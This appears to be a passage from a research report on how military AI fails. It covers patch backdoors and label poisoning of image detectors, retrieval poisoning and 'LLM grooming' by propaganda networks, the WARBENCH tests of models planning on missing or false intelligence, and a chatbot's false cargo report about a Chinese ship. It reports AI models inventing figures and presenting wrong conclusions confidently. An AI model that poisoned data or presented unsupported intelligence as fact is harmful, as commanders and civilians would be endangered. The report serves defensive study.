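Image detectors seem harder to poison, at least in the published test closest to military targeting. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organization TNO used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small colored patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck", so that the detector would call anything with the patch a military truck.

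With 20 percent of the training pictures poisoned, the patch worked at most 10 percent of the time. With 30 percent poisoned, it worked up to 39 percent of the time, and with 40 percent, up to 52 percent. With 40 percent poisoned, the detector's score on clean pictures also fell from 94 to about 72, which any tester would notice. In many cases, the detector called clean pictures trucks about as often as patched ones. Much of the patch's apparent success therefore came from the wrong labels confusing the detector in general, not from the patch itself.

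The test can't show whether the attack depended on the share of pictures corrupted or on their number. Thirty percent of the whole collection of 1,456 pictures is only 437, and the training set was smaller, so the number corrupted was not far from the 250 documents that worked on language models. A collection of a million pictures is fairly safe if the share matters, because an enemy would have to corrupt about a third of it, but it is no safer than a small one if the number matters. Liezenga and colleagues say that researchers need larger military datasets to assess the risk.

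The Dutch team suggests that an enemy could put physical patches on vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to film. That would get the patch into the pictures, but in the experiment the attacker also controlled the labels. A drone's owner labels its footage, and a careful analyst will still label a tank with a strange patch as a tank. The detector would then learn that the patch makes no difference. The enemy would therefore also need someone inside the labeling process. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate. Some attacks leave every label correct, but they are hard to make both effective and invisible to people.

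### False documents and propaganda sites

Many language models use retrieved documents as well as their training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for the documents that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question. The collection may be the web, a company's files or, in a system such as Maven, documents that users upload.

A planted document corrupts the answer if the search selects it and the model then repeats it. Suppose the search passes the five best matches to the model. If the collection has 200 genuine reports on a large port, a false one must outrank almost all of them to be included, but a false report on a small village with only two genuine reports will easily be included. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable coverage a data void.

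The think tank Demos tested how public AI models handle real disinformation. Its researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). One claim was that Ukraine used dead soldiers in meat products. The researchers asked five models about the claims in English, German and French, and collected about 3,000 answers (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026).

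All five models cited the group favorably at least once. In 16.6 percent of answers, they endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning that the group is under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said that the raw models in the study lack the safeguards of its finished product. These are fair objections to a claim about what ordinary users see, but they are less reassuring about military software, which contractors may also build on raw models.

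Russia's Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to feed propaganda to AI models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training text. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that recycle Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network's operators have not explained its purpose, so the evidence that it was built to feed AI models is mostly circumstantial.

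Whether the tactic works is disputed. The company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure questions meant to get around safety filters, and had counted answers as failures even when the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and found far fewer failures.

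Later studies have a wider scope. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines two models on subjects that mainstream media had ignored. Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models for the largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

| Study | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or served Russian claims |
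| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, some famous and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims by a fake rights group | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

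The studies define failure differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they probably differ mostly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what a member of the public will see. An intelligence analyst who asks about one depot or one village is closer to the conditions in which the two models failed about 70 percent of the time. None of these studies tested a military system, and a classified system may not search the open web.

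Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, not grooming, explain the failures. If the network had corrupted the models' training, they reason, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions. But the 34 answers that cited it were almost all to narrow questions on which little else was available. This is good evidence that the network had not successfully poisoned the training data, at least as of April 2025. It is less reassuring about retrieval, because an enemy can write the only available page on an obscure subject.

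The covert Pravda network may also matter less than Russia's official media. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research center, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers but 9.8 percent of English ones. The Pravda network supplied 1 percent of those citations, and the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't fully explain why assistants cite them. The answers were generally factual, but the difference between languages should concern anyone who uses such an assistant to research Russian forces in Russian.

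### Retraining on Ukraine's battlefield footage

A model that is never retrained gives an enemy no new chance to poison its training, but it loses accuracy as the war changes. Detectors failed in Ukraine's snow and will presumably need new pictures to recognize bombers with tires on them and trucks with stripes. Each round of retraining corrects some of this drift but also adds new data that an enemy may have influenced.

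Ukraine has more of this data than anyone else. In March 2026 it opened its battlefield data to allies that want to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). The data includes millions of annotated video frames, according to the defense minister (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Resilience Media reports that the platform is updated in near real time and that its data is also used to train the detectors in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*). An American company also offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for training (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage*, 2026).

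Russia can influence this footage without access to Ukraine's computers, because much of it shows Russian vehicles and positions. If a wooden decoy launcher fools the person who labels the video, the model learns from it as an example of a real launcher. Sharing the footage could also spread a bad batch of labels to dozens of companies, whose products would then fail in the same way. There is no public evidence that Russia has tried to corrupt the archive.

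A simple model shows the conflict between the two threats. Suppose a detector loses *g* percentage points of accuracy per day to drift and recovers them at each retraining, every *T* days. Each retraining has a probability *q* of admitting effective poison, which does total damage *C* before someone fixes it. The average loss is then

loss = *gT*/2 + *qC*/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*qC*/*g*).

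Suppose the detector loses half a point a day, *q* is 1 percent, and a poisoned model loses 20 points for 50 days, so *C* is 1,000. With retraining every 90 days, like Maven's routine cycle in 2024, the detector loses an average of 22.6 points, nearly all from drift. With daily retraining, it loses an average of 10.3 points, nearly all from poison. The best interval is about six days, with an average loss of 3.2 points. If better screening of new data cut *q* to a quarter of its value, the best interval would halve to about three days, so screening helps an army keep up with changes on the battlefield as well as protecting it from sabotage.

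These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that poisoned data causes errors at random. An enemy with a working trigger would save it for an important day, when the damage could be far greater than the average. The risk also depends on how an army retrains its model. If it adds new footage to an archive that only grows, the poison stays and can accumulate. If it drops old footage, the poison eventually leaves the training data, and training on clean footage may weaken what the model learned from it. But dropping old footage also removes last winter's images of snow just before the next winter.

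### Has anyone poisoned a fielded military system?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of an enemy poisoning an AI system that a military was using. The Dutch test was laboratory work on a small set of public pictures, the language-model experiments used models the researchers trained themselves, and the propaganda studies examined commercial chatbots.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A military that found a trigger would have good reason to keep it secret, and a trigger that nobody has used yet produces no errors to investigate. A successful attack could also be mistaken for ordinary drift, because in both cases a detector that did well in tests misses tanks in the field. Investigators would need the original training data and earlier versions of the model to tell the two apart, and an army that retrains overnight may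 not have kept them.

An enemy has easier options than poisoning, which can take months and may fail without the attacker knowing. A commander can order camouflage nets and paint today. This may be why the public record from Ukraine includes many decoys but no confirmed poisoning.

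## How do language models advise when intelligence is missing or false?

A language model can give false advice even if nobody has poisoned it or planted a document for it to find. Incomplete or conflicting reports may be enough, and they are common in war. The Pentagon nevertheless wants language models to combine reports. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's plan to put commercial models on classified networks to "streamline data synthesis" and support decisions in combat.

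### Why the text stays fluent when facts are missing

An image detector chooses from a fixed list of labels. If nothing in the picture scores high enough, it draws no box, and if it draws a wrong one, an analyst can compare the label with the picture. A language model has no such list. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁),

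where *x* is everything the model received and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer. The formula contains no term for whether a statement is true.

An officer might ask a language model to summarize a file on an enemy battalion that doesn't give its number of tanks. The model still assigns a probability to every token that could follow "the battalion has". If its training text describes many battalions with about 30 tanks, "30" may be more probable than "an unknown number of". If the model writes "30", the officer reads a figure that comes from battalions in other wars. Developers can train a model to write "unknown" more often, but this helps only if the model does so when the information is missing.

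A language model can also wrongly combine conflicting reports. Suppose one report puts 12 tanks at the north bridge and another puts 30 at the south bridge. The reports may describe the same unit on different days, or one may be false. The summary "about 40 tanks hold the two bridges" reads well, but neither report supports it.

Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written that the main force is at the south bridge, the sentences that follow, including the reasons it gives, will tend to fit that claim. An officer who checks only whether the argument is consistent will probably find that it is. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake, but an early error in the reasoning can carry through to the end.

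### The WARBENCH test

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) observed that few benchmarks systematically assessed how models behave in military decision-making. In March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *WARBENCH*, the most detailed public test of what models do with bad intelligence. They gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They cut large wars down to single engagements, replaced the names of countries and places with generic ones, and asked each model to draft a course of action.

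Three language models scored each plan out of ten, with up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues averaged the three scores and divided by ten to get a "decision quality" between 0 and 1. They also measured legal compliance, the share of cases in which a plan respected a legal constraint that applied to it. The table gives the scores with complete briefings, first in the models' standard mode and then with explicit reasoning, which only five of the nine tested models supported.

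| Model | Decision quality | Legal compliance | Decision quality with reasoning | Legal compliance with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 0.85 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 0.82 | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 0.79 | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 82.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 0.72 | 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 75.6% | – | – |
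| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5% | 0.20 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 31.0% | – | – |

(The decision-quality scores for DeepSeek and Llama 4 are averages of their results on four kinds of terrain, weighted by the number of scenarios.)

Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. These newer models may perform better.

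To imitate missing intelligence, Li and colleagues deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the sentences in each briefing. To imitate false intelligence, they replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. These are the results they state for Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer:

| Briefing | Decision quality |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.84 |
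| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

The paper plots the other results, including those at 80 percent, as curves. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40 percent of the facts were contradictory. Claude still scored almost three times as high with the contradictory briefing as Llama did with a complete one, so the choice of model mattered more than the quality of the intelligence.

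False reports did much more damage than missing information. With 40 percent of the briefing affected, Claude's score fell by 0.10 when sentences were missing and by 0.36 when they were contradictory. The paper's conclusion describes a "catastrophic performance collapse" when 40 percent of the information is degraded, but for Claude that description fits only the contradictory reports.

Li and colleagues also read the plans and found that the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification when more than 40 percent of a briefing was missing. If the deletions removed the terrain and the location of civilians but left the troop numbers, for example, the plan often became a simple comparison of those numbers. This creates a danger that the score doesn't capture, because a plan that never mentions civilians can look the same whether none are nearby or the report about them is missing.

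When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one arbitrarily and ignore the other. Suppose a source that is right 80 percent of the time puts the enemy at the north bridge, and an independent source that is right 60 percent of the time puts it at the south bridge. If those are the only two possibilities and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the north bridge is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73 percent.

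A planner who follows the better source will be wrong 27 percent of the time, and one who picks a report at random will be wrong half the time. If the plan presents either planner's choice of bridge as fact, the commander won't know it is uncertain and may not send a drone to check.

Explicit reasoning raised decision quality by only 0.02 on average, equivalent to a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale. It improved legal compliance more, removing between a quarter and a third of the remaining failures in the four large models, though only 6 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. Li and colleagues found that models that wrote out their steps were more likely to mention the legal limits before choosing a plan. They suggest asking a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. But the reported gains come from complete briefings, so they don't establish that reasoning helps a model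 notice a missing or false report.

The small models' poor results matter because an army may need to run one on a laptop when jamming cuts its connection to a data center. Jamming would also stop some reports from arriving, so the army might have to rely on a weaker model when its information is also worse. Developers often compress a model to fit on a laptop by storing its parameters less precisely. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 to 4 bits per parameter cut its legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent, even with complete briefings.

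### How much of the drop is the models' fault?

Even a perfect planner would lose points when information is missing. Li and colleagues did not test human officers on the same scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effect of bad reasoning from that of missing information.

They interpret the steep drop between 40 and 60 percent as a sign that models fail suddenly once they lose too much context, but there may be a simpler explanation. If every important fact appears in two sentences of the briefing and a share *r* of the sentences is removed at random, a fact is lost only when both of its sentences are removed, with a probability of about *r*². At 20, 40 and 60 percent, the briefing would lose 4, 16 and 36 percent of its facts. Claude lost 2, 12 and 38 percent of its original score. Real briefings repeat some facts more than others, so the close match is partly luck, but a curve of this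 shape can occur without any breakdown in reasoning.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate for contradictory reports. With 40 percent of the statements replaced, 36 percent of the facts would still have two true statements, 48 percent would have one true and one false, and 16 percent would have only false ones. A planner who chose at random between conflicting statements would be right on 60 percent of the facts. Claude kept 57 percent of its score, which fits the observation that models choose arbitrarily. A human couldn't reliably choose between two sources that look equally credible either, but a good officer can ask for another report or draft a plan that works in both cases.

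The scoring rubric gives no credit for asking for more information. An answer such as "these reports conflict, so check the bridge before moving" might be the best advice available, yet it could lose points on targets and timing. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from one that is sensibly cautious. Li and colleagues' reading of the plans suggests that most were confidently wrong, but they give no count.

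One of the published plans shows both the models' weakness and the difficulty of scoring them. In a scenario modeled on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena, in Chad, government troops must reopen a road past a building that rebels hold next to a crowded hospital. Given a complete briefing, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although its plan noted that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters. The plan turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams. It also ruled out tank fire that might bring the building down on the hospital, but had the snipers shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' trucks. Li and colleagues point out that trucks burning in the courtyard next to the hospital could have killed many of the civilians the plan was meant to protect.

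These are serious mistakes in a plan that reads well. But Li and colleagues also fault DeepSeek for ordering troops to identify a hostile act before firing, a rule they call paralyzing. Some of the rebels in this battle are children, and another reviewer might consider the rule the most responsible part of the plan. A low score can therefore partly reflect a disagreement about how much risk soldiers should accept.

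Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also the three judges, so each supplied a third of its own score. Li and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that they agreed in 89 percent of cases when the judges used a checklist and 71 percent when they didn't. This supports using a checklist, but the comparison covered legal violations rather than tactics, and specialists in military law designed the checklists.

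AI judges are also inconsistent. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had two models rule on 378 moves in nine scripted games, then repeated the rulings with the same dice rolls. A judge that could only adjust a rulebook's decision changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes the second time, while a judge free to decide outcomes itself changed 14 to 16 percent. Epstein cautions that these results may not apply to grading with a rubric. Random disagreement of this size would mostly average out over 136 scenarios, so it can't explain Claude's drop from 0.84 to 0.48, though it could explain much of a 0.02 gain in a single model. But all five models improved with reasoning, which would happen by chance only about once in 32 times, so the small gain is probably real.

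Using anonymized history could bias the results in either direction. The Chad briefing still mentions a Harmattan dust storm, a presidential palace, and rebels who have crossed 600 kilometers of desert. A model that recognized the battle could fill gaps in the briefing from memory, which it couldn't do in a new war. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could continue from memory, but their more sensitive statistical check works only on models whose internal probabilities are available, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini. But a real staff knows which army it is fighting and can ask for maps or a new drone flight, so the benchmark may be harder than the job. Li and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to resolve conflicts between historical sources, so some of what the benchmark treats as true depends on a language model's ability to judge contradictory reports,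 which is what the benchmark was meant to test.

### Better results from news of the Iran war

A test with real, incomplete news produced a more favorable result. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models at 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, 2026, from the eve of the first strikes on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighboring countries. At each moment, the researchers gave the models only the news published up to then and asked what would happen next. The war began after the models' training ended, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. The test included 42 questions with outcomes that the researchers could later check, and 5 broader ones.

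The models often gave more weight to incentives and material limits than to political statements, and at several early moments some of them predicted escalation before it happened. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments. At first they tended to predict rapid containment, but they shifted toward a longer regional conflict as the news came in. The early forecasts were too optimistic, since Iran was still striking at US forces in November. Li, Li and Zhou also cite an earlier test, EvolveCast (2025), in which models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently.

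These findings are compatible with the poor scores in WARBENCH. News reports in the first week of a war are incomplete and some are wrong, but the researchers did not replace two-fifths of the facts with credible falsehoods, as WARBENCH did. Forecasting whether oil prices will rise also requires less precision than deciding which building to attack. A model may therefore be useful for explaining a war but unsafe for identifying what is inside a particular building or ship.

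### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18.

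The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

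Officials discovered the mistake just before the planned operation, when they examined the intelligence behind the report. Armed troops were already preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to CNN's story as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The military called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

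CNN's account depends on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Two described the boarding party, and two described the aircraft. One said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war"; the second claim is that person's judgment of what China would have done. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the destination. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

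Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. Their letter attributes the ship report to Special Operations Command Pacific and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The letter cites press coverage for the incident, so it is weak independent confirmation.

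How the chatbot made the error is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a hallucination, in which the chatbot made up its conclusion. It might instead have misread a real entry in the manifest, or linked an intercept about some other cargo to this ship. The remedy would depend on the cause. An analyst could catch a misread entry by looking at the manifest, but would have to check which ship the intercept concerned to catch a false link. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, or whether its answer expressed any doubt.

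As far as anyone has reported, China and Iran planted no false information; the manifest and the intercepts were genuine, and the chatbot misinterpreted them. But the analyst's report was a false input for the commanders, which put them in much the same position as officers who receive a forged document, except that the mistake came from their own side.

The second use of AI, putting the findings into the standard format, made the mistake harder to see. It added no evidence about the cargo but apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence work. An officer who saw the claim in a chatbot's answer might have asked for the manifest, but a familiar report format suggests that a trained analyst has already checked the claim.

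A false report can also spread to other systems. If three analysts used it in their own summaries, a search for the ship would find four documents making the same claim about the cargo, but as with an outdated database entry, the repetition would add no evidence. The false claim reached commanders quickly because it was in the format they were used to, whereas in Minab a correct note about the school never reached the people who chose the targets.

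CNN's sources said that the military has no common standard for checking AI-generated information, and that similar errors had happened before. They did not say how many, so it is impossible to estimate how often such reports get through. It is also unclear whether anyone withdrew the false report from every system that had received it.

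## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

US officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship just before troops boarded it, but nobody corrected the outdated entry on the Minab school in time. Human approval protects against bad inputs only if the approver can tell that a recommendation is wrong and is willing to reject it.

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two opposite ways. They tend either to accept it despite evidence that should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias, or to reject it even when it is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. The same staff can do both, for instance by trusting a detector for months and then ignoring it after one embarrassing mistake.

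Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, or errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Three experiments with simulated military decisions all tested errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about errors of omission, such as an analyst overlooking a camouflaged launcher because the software drew no box around it.

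### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024), the largest of the three studies, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Respondents practiced on five pictures, then completed ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after answering, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

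Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it should have contradicted their initial answers in about half of those rounds, however good they were at the task. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they changed roughly 46 percent of the answers it contradicted. Some of those changes were improvements, so this figure measures the influence of the advice rather than respondents' errors.

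The AI adviser's influence depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer on AI advice. That chance peaked at 25 percent further up the index and fell to 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so few were true experts, and a low rate of change could reflect stubbornness as well as good judgment. Their interpretation has better support from a separate result. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

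### West Point cadets and the public

Most of those respondents would never have to identify an aircraft for an army. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide.

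| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The often-quoted rates, 3.9 percent for the cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates exclude those rounds but still include ones in which the respondent had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no right answer to give up. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If both groups were about as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave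 up roughly 10 percent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public roughly 35 percent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would be 89 percent of those rounds. But cadets who were right about three-quarters of the time would already have agreed with most of that advice, so the count seems to include people who kept a correct answer. It can't show that aversion is more common than automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues conclude, or that aversion is equally common in both groups.

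Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and high-stakes decisions makes cadets more careful, but caution that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public group. They took the survey three years after the public group, when chatbots had become common. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

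The analysis also adjusted for AI background, which had no measurable effect of its own on whether people followed wrong advice. That counts against the simplest explanation, that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. Military training in general might have protected them, or they might have tried harder at a task that resembled their future job.

### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people responded to a robot whose advice was useless. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard or read the robot's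 opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so they would take the task seriously. The robot told participants it could make mistakes. It didn't actually analyze the pictures, and it contradicted participants in half the trials regardless of whether they were right.

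| Result | 135 undergraduates, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Because the robot disagreed with participants only half the time, accuracy over all trials fell less, to about 63 and 53 percent. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

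Participants didn't know that the robot's advice was random. The online group rated the robot's ability 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If someone who is right 65 percent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 percent of the time, changing their answer when the two disagree is sensible. Given that belief, the chance that the person is right is only about 32 percent (0.65 × 0.2 against 0.35 × 0.8). The mistake was the belief about the robot, and participants couldn't correct it because nobody told them which answers had been right. Armies often have the same problem, since they may not learn whom a strike killed until months later, if at all.

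Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real target identification and that future studies should include soldiers. The task was mainly a memory test, but it is still useful to compare it with the aircraft experiments, in which people could look at the aircraft's wings and tail. The accuracy figures imply that the undergraduates in the memory task gave up about half of their right answers when the robot disagreed.

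The figures for those tasks were roughly 35 percent for the young public and 10 percent for the cadets. Different people took part, but some of the gap probably comes from what they could check, since a participant with only a fading memory of a symbol had little basis for overruling the robot.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Whether extra reviewers help also depends on what they can check. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The catch rates in this example are assumed.

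A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a new photograph of each site, catches 80 of the 100 errors. A second reviewer with another independent source catches 80 percent of the remaining 20, which leaves 4. A reviewer who sees only the false record that misled the system might catch 10, perhaps because a date or a coordinate looks odd. A second reviewer with the same record will notice mostly the same oddities, and might catch 2 more. In general,

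errors that remain = *E*(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂),

where *E* is the number of errors, *c*₁ the share that the first reviewer catches, and *c*₂ the share of the remaining errors that the second one catches.

| Reviewers' evidence | Errors left after one review | Errors left after two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate sources | 20 | 4 |
| Separate sources, but reviewers drop half of their objections | 60 | 36 |
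| The same false record | 90 | 88 |

The middle row adds automation bias. If reviewers give up half of their correct objections when the machine's recommendation contradicts them, as the undergraduates did, each catches only 40 percent of the errors, and two reviews leave nine times as many errors as they would without the bias. Separate evidence is therefore of limited use unless reviewers trust it over the machine.

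Two approvals based on the same false record add no evidence, but they may still reassure an officer. In the drone experiment, even random agreement raised people's confidence.

Adding reviewers means more correct recommendations are rejected, even when the reviewers have good evidence. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct recommendations that reach them, two reviewers together reject about 88 of the 900. That may be acceptable when the reviewers prevent 96 wrong strikes, but less so if the recommendations are warnings of incoming missiles.

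### The Patriot shootdowns

US Patriot air-defense batteries fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they destroyed friendly jets. Patriot had classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) and the second, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three airmen who died.

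Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defense artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory for a review because he worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Other evidence supports his concerns. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that for 12 years the Army had trained Patriot's control officers mainly on ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of using the automated settings by default, so the crews were partly doing what their organization had taught them.

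The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, examined Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that combat identification systems had performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Without that other data, a greater role for operators would have helped only to a limited extent, because a crew that sees only the misclassified track, like a reviewer who has only the false record, has little basis for spotting the error.

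It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was automation bias in the strict sense, which requires that the crews had evidence that should have made them doubt the machine. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, calls the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The two shootdowns do show that trained soldiers can accept a false label when lives are at stake, a condition the experiments could only simulate.

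### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

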